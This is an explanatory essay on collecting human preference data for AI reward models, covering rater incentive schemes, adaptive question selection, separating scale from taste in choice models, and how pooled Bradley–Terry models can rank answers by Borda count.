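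Individuals had their own biases, though as a group they favored the left side only slightly. Allowing for these individual biases improved the models far more than allowing for individual differences in precision. Accuracy fell by three or four percentage points over the 120 choices. In the companion study, *An Economist and a Psychologist Form a Line* (2020), people chose from larger sets and made more errors as the number of lines grew. Developers who ask raters to rank up to nine responses at once may see a similar rise in errors.

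Higher pay made people look at the lines more often and take slightly longer, but it did not make them more accurate. The stakes may have been too low. Choosing a line 10 pixels too short cost $1 only if the computer drew that choice, which had a 1 in 60 chance, so the average cost was less than two cents. Duffy and Smith mention another possibility, that extra effort doesn't help with this task. In several experiments they cite where higher pay did improve accuracy, participants could count dots or other shapes. Paying raters more may therefore help when they can check something, such as the price of a new boiler, and do little when the answers differ only in tone.

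### Paying raters to agree

Raters of AI outputs are rarely affected by their choices. The rater who compares the two boiler answers may not own a boiler, in which case she will never find out if she picked the worse one. A developer could change this by having raters bring their own questions and using one of their choices, drawn at random, to decide which assistant they use for the following week. PRISM attached a smaller consequence to ratings by continuing each conversation with the model that the participant had scored highest. But when answers have consequences, a rater may also misreport her preferences to influence which questions come next.

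It is much easier to pay raters for agreeing with one another. This works well if the question has a right answer that most raters can find, but on matters of taste it rewards guessing the majority's answer. Suppose a rater prefers y but expects 70% of the others to pick x, and she earns 10 cents for matching another rater chosen at random. She earns 7 cents on average if she reports x and 3 cents if she reports y. If all the raters who prefer y reason this way, the data will show unanimous support for x. Rejecting applicants who disagree too often with the researchers, as OpenAI did, similarly tempts applicants to guess the researchers' answers instead of giving their own.

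The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Part of her payment depends on the accuracy of her prediction. The rest is an information score, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

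The average is the geometric mean. The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who prefers y will give a higher estimate of y's popularity than someone who prefers x will, so she should also expect the group to underestimate it.

Suppose every rater starts out believing there is a two-thirds chance that 90% of raters prefer x and a one-third chance that only 60% do. A rater who prefers y takes her own preference as a sign that y is fairly popular, so she now expects 70% of raters to pick x. A rater who prefers x expects 82.5% to pick it. If the other raters answer honestly, the average information scores are as follows.

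| Rater's preference | Score for reporting x | Score for reporting y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.01 | −0.31 |
| y | −0.13 | 0.20 |

Both raters do best by telling the truth, even though the one who prefers y still believes she is in the minority. If raters had been paid for agreement, the developer would have seen 100% support for x whether actual support was 90% or 60%.

The proof assumes that the group is large, that its members start with the same beliefs, and that people with the same opinion draw the same conclusion from it. These assumptions are doubtful for raters from different countries, who may begin with very different ideas of what is popular. Each rater must also expect the others to be honest, and the scheme has other stable outcomes in which raters are dishonest. For example, if everyone swapped the labels x and y, nobody would gain by switching back alone.

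Very few raters could work out the table, so they have to trust the developer's claim that honesty pays. When Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about research misconduct in 2012, they told some respondents that a truth serum would determine how much money went to a charity of their choice. In that group 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The promise seems to have increased candour, but respondents may have been reacting to being told that honesty would be rewarded, rather than to the formula itself. A truth serum also can't correct an answer that a rater reports honestly but chose while skimming.

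### Planted comparisons

Developers can use induced values more directly by including comparisons whose better answer they already know, for instance by adding a factual error to one of two identical responses. If raters earn a bonus for getting these right and can't tell which ones they are, the method resembles random-decision payment and gives raters a financial reason to be careful on every comparison. However, raters also learn what the developer counts as right, and on a contested pair they may give the developer's opinion instead of their own.

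Obvious planted pairs, like attention checks, are a poor test of how well people judge contested pairs. In the line experiment, the same people were right about 99% of the time when the difference was 40 pixels and 52% of the time when it was 1 pixel.

Planting differences of several sizes is more useful. If the developer adds one, two or four errors to otherwise identical responses, she can measure how a rater's accuracy rises with the size of the difference. Suppose a rater picks the error-free response over one with a single error 60% of the time, and also picks the short boiler answer over the thorough one 60% of the time. If the rater's noise is symmetric, the two boiler answers are about as hard for her to separate as the responses with one error and none. The short answer may still be better for her by a different amount, because equally valuable differences can be harder or easier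 to see. In the line example, 10 pixels were worth $1 whether the lines were long or short, though the difference is harder to see between long lines.

Pairs of nearly equal answers are best for detecting a rater's bias to one side. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a rater who favours the left by 1 will choose the left-hand answer 73% of the time when two answers are equally good. When one answer is better by 5, she will pick it 99.8% of the time when it is on the left and 98.2% when it is on the right, a difference that would take many hundreds of planted pairs to detect. A few dozen pairs would reveal the same bias if the two answers in each differed only in trivial wording.

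## Choosing the next question from earlier answers

The most useful number of errors to plant in a response differs between raters, and the developer can't know it in advance. In an adaptive design, the developer finds it by choosing each question based on earlier answers.

### Staircases

In a staircase, the simplest adaptive design, the question gets harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any error. The developer might start with eight planted errors, remove one whenever the rater picks the clean response twice running, and add one whenever she picks the flawed response. If she is right 90% of the time at some level, she gets two in a row right 81% of the time, so the task usually gets harder. At 60% accuracy that falls to 36%, and the task usually gets easier. The level settles where the two moves are equally likely:

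p² = 0.5, so p = 0.707

The staircase finds the number of planted errors at which the rater picks the clean response 70.7% of the time. The usual estimate is the average of the levels at which the staircase changed direction. Requiring three correct answers instead of two would move the target to 79.4%.

An even simpler staircase can find a point of indifference, and it works for questions that have no correct answer. Suppose the developer has versions of the thorough boiler answer at many lengths. She shows a longer version next if the rater picks the thorough answer over the short one, and a shorter version if the rater doesn't. If extra length makes the thorough answer less attractive, the length will hover around the point where the rater picks each answer half the time. Participants can learn to predict a staircase, so experimenters often run two from different starting points and switch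 between them at random.

Staircases need almost no assumptions about the rater. But each question depends only on the last answer or two, and the result is a single point on her psychometric function, which doesn't show the curve's slope.

### What an answer is worth

Bayesian methods use all of the earlier answers. Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST in 1983. It places each question at the most probable threshold so far, but takes the steepness of the curve as known. The Psi method, which Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published in 1999, estimates the steepness as well and picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty. Watson's QUEST+ (2017) extends this to more unknowns and to questions with more than two possible replies. Psi and QUEST+ share the same steps:

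1. List hypotheses about the rater, such as every combination of threshold and steepness, and give each a starting probability, called the prior.
2. For each available question, calculate how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty about the hypotheses. This is the expected information gain.
3. Ask the question with the largest gain.
4. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the answer well and lower the others.
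5. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the questions run out.

The second step measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer has 1 bit of uncertainty if both replies are equally likely, 0.47 bits if the chances are 90% and 10%, and none if the reply is certain. The gain is

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known

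Suppose every hypothesis about a rater predicts that she is equally likely to choose x or y. Her answer has 1 bit of uncertainty, and it would still have 1 bit if the developer knew which hypothesis was true, so the gain from asking is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Now suppose half of the hypotheses predict that she'll choose x 90% of the time and the other half predict 10%. Her answer again has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the true hypothesis would reduce that to 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If she chooses x, the probability of the first half of the hypotheses rises to 90%, and the gain from asking the same question again would be only 0.21 bits.

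Adaptive questions can save people a lot of time. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) tested a general version of these methods in two experiments with 200 participants in total. In the experiment that measured ability, where answers were right or wrong, the adaptive method reduced the number of test items needed by 30–40%.

### Easy questions

A developer who picks the questions whose answers she is least able to predict will pick ones that the rater can't answer reliably. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast someone wants it to move. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the question that splits the range in half is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference that hardly anyone could notice.

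At the time, a popular method called volume removal scored questions only by how evenly the predicted answers split, so it gives the same score to the two questions worth 0 and 0.53 bits. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. They argue that the method worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find the highest-scoring question.

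Information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. The team compared the two methods with 15 people who judged simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 who judged a real robot reaching past obstacles. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also said less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

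Before participants began, the researchers had them rank the features of the task to make their answers more consistent. The study therefore provides less evidence about people who come to a question without a settled view. Bıyık and colleagues also note that the method can identify easy questions only if its model of the person is accurate.

They added a stopping rule, which ends the session when no remaining question is worth asking, given drawbacks such as the time it takes to answer. They prove that if no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either. The proof assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another once her preference is known, which is false if she has an unknown bias toward one side.

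Suppose a rater may prefer either boiler answer and may lean toward either side of the layout, with all four combinations equally likely. If the answer she prefers is on the side she leans toward, she picks it. Otherwise, she picks at random. Asking the question once gives an average of 0.19 bits of information about her preference. Asking it in both layouts gives 0.5 bits, more than twice as much, because half the time she picks the same answer in both, which only a preference for that answer can produce. If the rule requires at least 0.2 bits from each question, it would stop before asking anything, although the two questions together would give more than the 0.4 bits required.

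Choosing questions one at a time can be short-sighted, so *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to choose them based on the information that the whole series will provide. The network can also focus on particular unknowns, so a developer could direct it towards what a rater prefers rather than the exact strength of her bias.

### Questions near the boundary

Very easy questions can also be useless. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an observer who watches an emergency doctor decide whom to treat for a heart attack. If the doctor thinks a missed heart attack is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, she should treat anyone with at least a 20% chance of having a heart attack. When every patient is either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, the observer can't infer this threshold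 from her decisions, because a doctor with any other threshold would make the same ones.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(p_c ε), where ε is the allowed margin of error and p_c is how common cases near the threshold are. If such cases are ten times rarer, the observer needs ten times as many decisions. An experimenter who can choose the cases needs far fewer. If patients' chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an observer would need around 200 decisions to narrow the threshold to a range of one percentage point. The experimenter could do it in seven by halving the range each time, provided that the doctor never made a mistake.

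The doctor in Laidlaw and Russell's example is uncertain about the patient but applies her threshold perfectly, whereas a rater's choices are noisy near her boundary. A good question must be close enough to the rater's boundary to distinguish between the hypotheses, but far enough from it that she can answer reliably.

Suppose a rater prefers the thorough boiler answer to the short one up to some boundary length, which the developer knows is either 200 or 400 words. The log-odds that she picks the thorough answer fall by 1 for every 50 extra words and are zero at her boundary. The table shows what the developer can expect to learn from one choice between the short answer and a version of the thorough one.

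| Length of thorough answer | Chance she picks it if her boundary is 200 words | Chance she picks it if her boundary is 400 words | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 95% | 99.9% | 0.02 bits |
| 200 words | 50% | 98% | 0.26 bits |
| 300 words | 12% | 88% | 0.47 bits |
| 400 words | 2% | 50% | 0.26 bits |

The best question lies midway between the two possible boundaries. The developer can't predict the answer, but the rater will find the choice fairly easy whichever boundary is hers.

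Questions get harder for the rater as the estimate improves. If the remaining candidates are 290 and 310 words, the best length to ask about is still 300, but the rater will pick the thorough answer either 45% or 55% of the time, depending on which candidate is correct. Each choice provides only 0.007 bits of information, so locating the boundary precisely takes many hard questions. The developer can often stop earlier, because a rater who is nearly indifferent loses little if she is given the answer she likes slightly less.

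### A bias from balanced questions

Market researchers have used adaptive questions since the late 1970s. In conjoint analysis, people compare products with different features, and the analyst works out how much each feature is worth to them. One widely used program, Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, selected pairs of products that seemed nearly equal in value to the person, a criterion known as utility balance. The person then said how strongly they preferred one product to the other.

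Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that choosing each question from earlier answers made the estimated values too high, and inflated small values by a larger proportion than big ones. They simulated 1,000 identical shoppers answering 20 questions each about a laptop bag. The shoppers' errors had no consistent direction, yet a feature with a true value of 10 came out at 11.8 on average, and the most valuable feature, worth 100, came out at 111.6. A $30 price difference, with a true value of 20, came out at 23.6. Analysts use the value of the price difference to convert the other values into dollars. Because it was inflated by a larger proportion than the value of the best feature, that feature seemed to be worth $142 instead of $150. A company that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

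Hauser and Toubia traced the bias to a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be a bidder who overestimated the prize. The program estimates the gap in value for many pairs and picks one whose gap looks small. Some gaps look small only because of errors in earlier answers, so the person's next answer tends to show a larger gap than predicted, and the estimates rise. When the researchers kept the balanced questions but drew fresh errors for the answers, the bias disappeared.

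The effect was harder to isolate with real people. Among 168 people randomly assigned to adaptive or fixed questions, the adaptive questions gave estimates that were 42% higher on average. The estimated value of a handle, for example, was $27.91 with adaptive questions and $15.54 with fixed ones. These gaps are much larger than those in the simulation, so they probably have other causes too, including chance differences between the groups.

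*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) replies that once the answers are collected, a Bayesian analyst can ignore how the questions were chosen. The program's choices depended only on answers already in the data, so they add no evidence about the person's preferences. Both arguments can be right, because Hauser and Toubia measured the average error across many simulated surveys of people with the same true values, and sound Bayesian estimates can be biased in that sense. The Bayesian argument requires a correct model of the answers and a record of every answer that influenced the questions. A developer who uses a rater's warm-up answers to pick questions and then discards those answers can't rely on it.

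Hauser and Toubia say that asking people only to choose, without saying how strongly they prefer their choice, can reduce the bias. The bias is therefore a smaller concern for ordinary comparisons of AI answers than for prices like those Whitfill and Slocum collected.

### Adaptive questions in economics

Economists have adapted the Bayesian approach to choices about money. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that starts with a model of how people weigh risks and delays, and with a prior over the model's unknown parameters. The procedure then gives each participant her own series of questions. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods.

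They also ran DOSE with real payments in a representative survey of 2,000 Americans. It was faster than the older methods, and its estimates of each person's attitudes to risk and delay were more stable over time. Its estimates of risk aversion were also more strongly linked to cognitive ability, as one would expect if the older measures were noisier.

Most laboratory studies find that a large majority of people are loss averse, meaning that they give a loss more weight than an equal gain. *Loss Attitudes in the US Population*, by the same team, used DOSE and found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant, giving losses less weight than gains. Better measurement may explain the difference, but some of it may come from who answered, since the earlier participants were mostly students.

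### Wrong assumptions and early mistakes

Bayesian methods can stop asking questions too soon if the developer underestimates the noise. Suppose a rater gives the answer that fits her preference 90% of the time, but the developer's model assumes 99%. The model starts with equal probability on two possible preferences, and the session ends when no question is expected to provide at least 0.1 bits of information. After one answer, the model assigns 99% probability to one preference. By its calculation, repeating the question would provide only 0.06 bits on average, so the session ends, with the wrong result for one rater in ten. With the correct noise level, the session would continue until the rater had given one answer two more times than the other. That would take 2.4 questions on average and give the wrong result for about one rater in 80.

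An early lapse can do more damage than a late one, because it affects more of the questions that follow. Suppose the rater's boundary is 300 words, but she isn't paying attention to the first question and picks a 400-word answer over the short one. A search that treats every answer as certain will then test only lengths above 400 words, whatever she answers later.

If the model allows for lapses, later answers can outweigh an early mistake. Choosing some questions at random, perhaps one in five, also helps. An adaptive procedure favors the questions its model predicts will be most informative, which can leave too little data to show that the model is wrong. For example, if every thorough answer the rater sees is about 300 words long, the developer won't discover that the rater also dislikes a 50-word version.

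In an adaptive procedure, participants can also answer dishonestly to get better offers later. Suppose someone values a mug at $5 and has to choose between the mug and $5.50. The next question offers the mug or $3 if she takes the money, and the mug or $8 if she takes the mug. The experimenter pays out one of her two choices at random. If she answers honestly, she gets $5.50 or a $5 mug, worth $5.25 on average. If she pretends to prefer the mug at first, she gets a $5 mug or $8, worth $6.50 on average. Random payment doesn't prevent this, because her first answer changes the second offer.

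Few participants could work out the best lie without knowing the procedure, but many might notice that turning down money leads to better offers. An experimenter can remove the incentive to lie by drawing the question that determines payment from a fixed list before the session starts. If the participant never gets that question, the experimenter uses her other answers to predict what she would have chosen. Answering honestly is then still her best strategy, as long as the predictions are good.

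Raters seldom receive what they choose, but a rule that stops the questions once their preferences seem clear can give them a different reason to misreport. A rater paid a flat fee can finish sooner by appearing decided, while one paid per question can earn more by appearing undecided.

### Language models that write the questions

The methods described so far choose from questions that a researcher has prepared. Language models can write new ones during a conversation and predict how different kinds of people would answer them.

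*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for most of the Bayesian steps. The model generates hypotheses about the person and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then writes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how someone matching each remaining hypothesis would reply. The system asks the question with the largest expected information gain.

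In one illustration, the system plays Twenty Questions to identify a famous man. The answer to "European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty beforehand, and 0.17 bits would remain if the system knew who he was, so the question's information gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain beforehand, at 0.89 bits, but knowing who he was would hardly help to predict it, so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

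The method raised the success rate at Twenty Questions by an average of 37 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a good question, across several models and types of target. Choudhury and colleagues also tested it on film preferences, with 200 written profiles and five questions per profile. It led to better recommendations than either simple prompting or choosing the question whose answer was hardest to predict. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than simple prompting, which supports Bıyık and colleagues' case for subtracting the person's own uncertainty.

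A second language model, rather than a person, answered the questions, and in the film test it also scored the recommendations against the profile it had been given. It had a written description of the tastes it was simulating, whereas a person may have to work out what she likes as she answers. Discarding hypotheses is also risky with real raters, because a single mistaken answer can eliminate the correct hypothesis. The researchers set the cut-off to allow for some error in the model's predictions, but did not test it on human mistakes.

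*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to investment advice. Its system can ask people to compare two portfolios, say which of two goals matters more, or confirm a strict rule, and can interpret free text. It scores every type of question on the same scale, by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. Its prior comes from a survey of American investors.

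The researchers tested GUIDE on five invented investors, played by a language model, who chose among 75 portfolios. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one for that investor. After one question, average regret was 0.28 for GUIDE and at least 0.65 for two earlier systems. By the fifth question, GUIDE's had fallen to 0.04. Most of the early lead seems to come from the prior and from a phase in which the system works out which goals matter. A version that had both features but could ask only for comparisons started at the same level.

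For two of the investors, the full system's regret rose and fell after its early low, while the comparison-only version kept improving and finished with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question of another type can look informative but disturb an already good estimate.

Each invented investor scored a portfolio by multiplying each of its features by a fixed weight and adding up the results. GUIDE assumes that people's preferences take this form, so the test could not show how well it works for someone whose preferences take another. Tiwari and colleagues call for studies with human participants.

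In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested their system on answers that real people had given before it existed. VISTA chooses questions from an existing survey rather than writing its own. It looks up the person's recorded answer to each question it selects, then predicts their answers to other questions. For 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions, by which point it had achieved 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a person's full set of answers would bring. A standard adaptive test achieved at most 42% of that improvement.

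VISTA was just 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the standard test, which implies that the full set of answers added only about 3 points. On a second survey of 858 Americans, VISTA achieved 63% of the possible improvement with a quarter of the questions, and the standard test did about as well.

Recorded answers contain real noise and biases, an advantage over simulated users. But the respondents answered in the survey's original order, so replaying their answers can't show how they would respond to a shorter, reordered set, or whether the questions would change their views. Xu and colleagues also tested the predictions on questions from the same survey, where someone who tends to agree with any statement will do so throughout. Learning that habit would improve the predictions without revealing anything about her values.

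A developer could test an adaptive questioner on people by randomly assigning raters to adaptive or randomly chosen questions, then giving everyone the same kind of ordinary comparisons a few days later. The better method is the one whose estimates predict those later choices more accurately. To reliably detect a difference of 3 percentage points at around 70% accuracy, each group would need about 3,700 later choices, or 75 raters making 50 each. The actual number is somewhat higher because choices by the same rater are not independent.

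## Separating what people value from how consistently they answer

No matter how developers choose their questions, they need a model to infer raters' values from the answers. A model can predict raters' choices well without separating how much they value something from how consistently they answer. Choice modellers have argued about this problem for decades, mostly using discrete choice experiments.

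### Building options from attributes

In a discrete choice experiment, the researcher builds each option from a few attributes and varies them separately. An answer about boilers might contain 0, 1 or 2 errors, be 100, 200 or 400 words long, include a safety warning or not, and have one of three tones. That makes 54 versions and 1,431 possible pairs, so each person sees only a small selection of the pairs. The doctors in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis using Physician Preferences from a Global Discrete Choice Experiment* (2026), for example, made 15 choices between invented antiviral treatments.

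When raters compare ordinary AI outputs, it is hard to tell whether they prefer length itself or what longer answers contain. An experimenter can avoid this problem by varying length and content separately, for example by writing long answers with errors and short ones without.

An efficient design uses the pairs that make the estimated weights most precise. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one choice gives about an attribute's weight is proportional to d²p(1 − p), where d is the difference in the attribute and p is the probability of choosing the better option. If the weight is 1 and nothing else differs, the best d is about 2.4, at which the rater picks the better option 92% of the time. A difference of 0.5 gives 13% as much information, and a difference of 6 gives 20%.

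The best difference depends on the weight, which is unknown, so researchers often run a pilot to estimate it roughly, as in *Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients* (2026).

Many experiments also include a dominated option, which is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. Choosing it suggests inattention or confusion. Twelve people chose one in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025), and excluding them did not significantly change any estimate. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* (2025) kept everyone who failed such checks, because excluding them could have made the sample less representative.

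### Scale times taste

Suppose a rater values an answer at β₁ for each unit of accuracy plus β₂ for each unit of brevity. These weights are her tastes. Her scale, α, is high if her choices follow those values closely and low if they don't. The log-odds of her choosing one answer over another are

α × (β₁ × difference in accuracy + β₂ × difference in brevity)

Doubling α and halving both weights leaves every probability unchanged. We can therefore estimate the products αβ₁ and αβ₂ from the choices, but not α or the βs separately. Analysts often say they set α to 1. Hess and Rose (2012) point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this just means they estimate only the product.

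Suppose rater A's estimated weights are 2.0 for accuracy and 1.0 for brevity, and rater B's are 1.0 and 0.5. If one answer is better by one unit of accuracy and the two are otherwise equal, A picks it 88% of the time and B picks it 73% of the time. This doesn't show that A cares twice as much about accuracy, because both raters would give up two units of brevity for one of accuracy. They make the same trade-off, and their weights differ only in scale.

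A careful rater can still have a low scale. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) define scale by how much a person's choices depend on factors outside the model. Rater B may care a great deal about tone, which this model leaves out. If so, she would give the same answers when asked again, whereas a careless rater would not.

### Comparing two groups

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of raters. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers that the unit in which these models measure value shrinks or grows with the amount of error. Their test for comparing two datasets has two stages:

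1. Fit each group separately. Then fit both together with one set of weights, but let a single number, λ, multiply all of the second group's weights. If the joint model fits much worse, the groups have different tastes.
2. If it doesn't, fit the joint model again with λ fixed at 1. If the fit is now much worse, the groups have the same tastes but different scales.

Analysts measure fit by the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the observed choices more probable. Suppose there are four attributes, and the log-likelihood is −1,100 for the separate models combined and −1,101 for the joint model with a free λ. Twice the difference is 2, well below the 7.8 needed to reject equal tastes at the 5% level. Fixing λ at 1 lowers the joint model's log-likelihood from −1,101 to −1,120. Twice that difference is 38, far above the threshold of 3.8, so the scales differ.

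The test needs at least two attributes, because with only one, λ can account for any difference between the groups. The test also can't compare scales when the groups' tastes differ. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* found significantly different tastes in South Africa and Zimbabwe, so it modelled the two countries separately instead of comparing their scales.

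A developer could use the same test on two versions of a question to see whether new wording changes what raters value or only how consistently they answer. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* applies the test to question formats, fixing the scale for one format at 1 and estimating the scales for the others.

A simpler approach is to compare ratios of weights, since α cancels when one weight is divided by another. The weight on accuracy divided by the weight on brevity is 2 for both A and B. If one attribute is a price, dividing another attribute's weight by the price weight gives what the person would pay for a unit of that attribute. *The impact of psychological distance on preferences for prenatal screening and diagnosis* (2025) compared two samples by such ratios so that differences in α would not affect the comparison.

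A ratio of two weights is unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If accuracy has a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, the ratio could plausibly be anything above about 1.8, and the data don't rule out a dislike of brevity. Hess and Train note a related problem with models that let the weight on price follow a bell curve across people. The average willingness to pay is undefined in these models because the curve includes zero.

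### Can a model separate the two across a population?

Researchers usually have too few answers from each person to estimate that person's weights, so they estimate how weights are distributed across the population. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) argued that many apparent differences in taste are differences in scale. Their model lets both scale and tastes vary randomly from person to person. They tested it on ten sets of choices on subjects such as medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. By two of their three criteria, models with a random scale beat the standard one in all ten. The new model also better described people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people whose choices look random.

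Hess and Rose accept that people differ in scale, but argue that a better fit doesn't show this. Multiplying random taste weights by a random scale produces a more flexible distribution, which may fit better for that reason alone. They demonstrated this on 17,020 choices between travel routes by 2,197 people in Denmark. When the taste weights followed a bell curve, adding a random scale raised the log-likelihood by 307, a very large gain. They then used log-normal distributions for both. The product of two log-normal variables is also log-normal, so the random scale added no flexibility. The gain fell to about 3, and the estimated spread in scale was not significantly different from zero.

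Hess and Train explain why differences in scale can't be separated from differences in what people value. If some people have larger weights than others on everything, which is a difference in scale, the weights will be correlated across people. But weights can also be correlated for other reasons. For example, anglers who care more than average about the number of fish at a site also tend to care more about the scenery. A model can estimate the total correlation, but not how much of it comes from scale.

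Hess and Rose have the stronger argument, because it follows from the equations and doesn't depend on the Danish data. Their argument doesn't undermine Swait and Louviere's test, which compares groups that the researcher can identify. Hess and Rose recommend linking scale to something observed or measuring it with extra data. *Guidance or Misdirection?* (2026) links scale to whether people received feedback during a health survey. For raters, the extra data could be repeated questions or response times.

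The choice of model can change the ratios too. A simple model of the Danish choices estimated the value of an hour of travel time at 37.91 kroner, while a model that also let scale vary estimated it at 8.65 kroner. Neither figure is safe to rely on, because both models assume that everyone trades time for money at the same rate, which is probably false.

### When effort depends on the question

Ratios remove a person's scale only if that scale is the same for every question. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) studies what happens when people try harder on some questions than on others. It reanalyses an experiment in which 1,224 Canadian high-school students each made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, with one choice counting for real money. Thirty choices came in simple lists, where the odds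 improved step by step, and the other 25 came in lists with no such obvious pattern.

Their model is

P(choose the riskier lottery) = E × P(prefer it) + (1 − E) × ½

Here E is the probability that the student makes enough effort to choose what she prefers. It resembles one minus the lapse rate, except that it can vary with the complexity of the question, the stakes and how many questions the student has already answered. Her preferences can also vary a little from one question to the next, because she may be unsure of her own attitude to risk. Belzil and Jagelka call this cognitive noise.

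Low effort and cognitive noise produce different errors. No attitude to risk can justify choosing a dominated lottery, or switching from safe to risky and back again while the risky lottery keeps getting better, so either one indicates low effort. About two-thirds of students made choices like these on the complex lists, compared with just over a tenth on the simple ones. Cognitive noise mostly affects close decisions, so it leads people to switch at slightly different points on equivalent lists.

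On the complex lists, the median student's estimated risk aversion was 0.91 when the model ignored effort and 0.60 when it included effort. On the simple lists, it was 0.68 either way. Guessing makes people look more cautious than they are when they prefer the risky lottery in most questions. Suppose a student prefers it in 20 of 25 questions but pays attention to only 60% of them. She will pick it about 17 times instead of 20, about 12 times when paying attention and 5 by guessing. Asking again wouldn't help, since she would guess about as often the second time. For the same reason, Belzil and Jagelka say, the correction that Gillen and colleagues developed for noisy measures can't remove this bias.

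The corrected figures for the two kinds of list, 0.60 and 0.68, are close, as they should be for the same students. But the model has no direct measure of effort, and it assumes that a student who isn't trying picks each lottery half the time. A student who instead takes the safe lottery whenever a question looks hard could still appear more cautious than she is.

Uneven effort could badly distort the estimated ratios between the weights of people who rate AI answers. Suppose a rater's true weights are 2.0 for accuracy and 1.0 for brevity. Differences in accuracy mostly occur between long technical answers, which she reads properly 60% of the time and otherwise judges at random. She picks the more accurate answer in only 73% of these pairs, which implies a weight of about 1.0. If she always pays attention to differences in brevity, she will appear to value the two attributes equally.

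### Pooling raters in a reward model

Developers usually train one reward model on the answers of many raters. If the raters differ only in scale, this does little harm. When A's and B's answers are pooled equally, an answer that is one unit more accurate wins 81% of the time, and one that is one unit briefer wins 68%. The implied weights on accuracy and brevity are 1.42 and 0.74, a ratio of 1.93 instead of 2. Both raters tend to pick the same answer in every pair, so pooling can't reverse their ranking.

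The effect is larger when raters also differ in taste. Suppose 60% of raters favour the short boiler answer and choose it 62% of the time, while the other 40% favour the thorough answer and choose the short one only 12% of the time. The thorough answer then wins 58% of comparisons, although most raters favour the short one. That may be a good result if the minority are more consistent because they care more. But if they just read more carefully, the developer has unintentionally given careful readers more weight.

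If nobody ever made an error, the short answer would win 60% of comparisons, however strongly the minority felt. Choices can show the strength of a preference only because people make errors.

### Rankings that follow Borda counts

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count when the data omit something that affects the answers, such as who gave them. Borda count is a voting rule that here amounts to the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. The proof assumes that the data are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score.

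Differences in taste, like uneven attention, can therefore put a response first even though most raters prefer another one. In the example below, the padded answer is the short answer plus filler, and raters always choose the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 10 | 4 | 7.6 | 60% |
| Short | 5 | 6 | 5.4 | 70% |
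| Padded | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 20% |

The thorough answer has the highest average value and beats each of the others 60% of the time. The short answer beats the thorough one only 40% of the time but beats the padded one every time, which gives the short answer the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores the short answer 0.31 above the thorough one. If the developer dropped the padded answer from the comparisons, the thorough one would come first. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers raters saw.

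Raters could also gain by lying. If the 60% who like the thorough answer best claimed to prefer the padded answer to the short one, the short answer's Borda count would fall to 40%, and the thorough answer would win.

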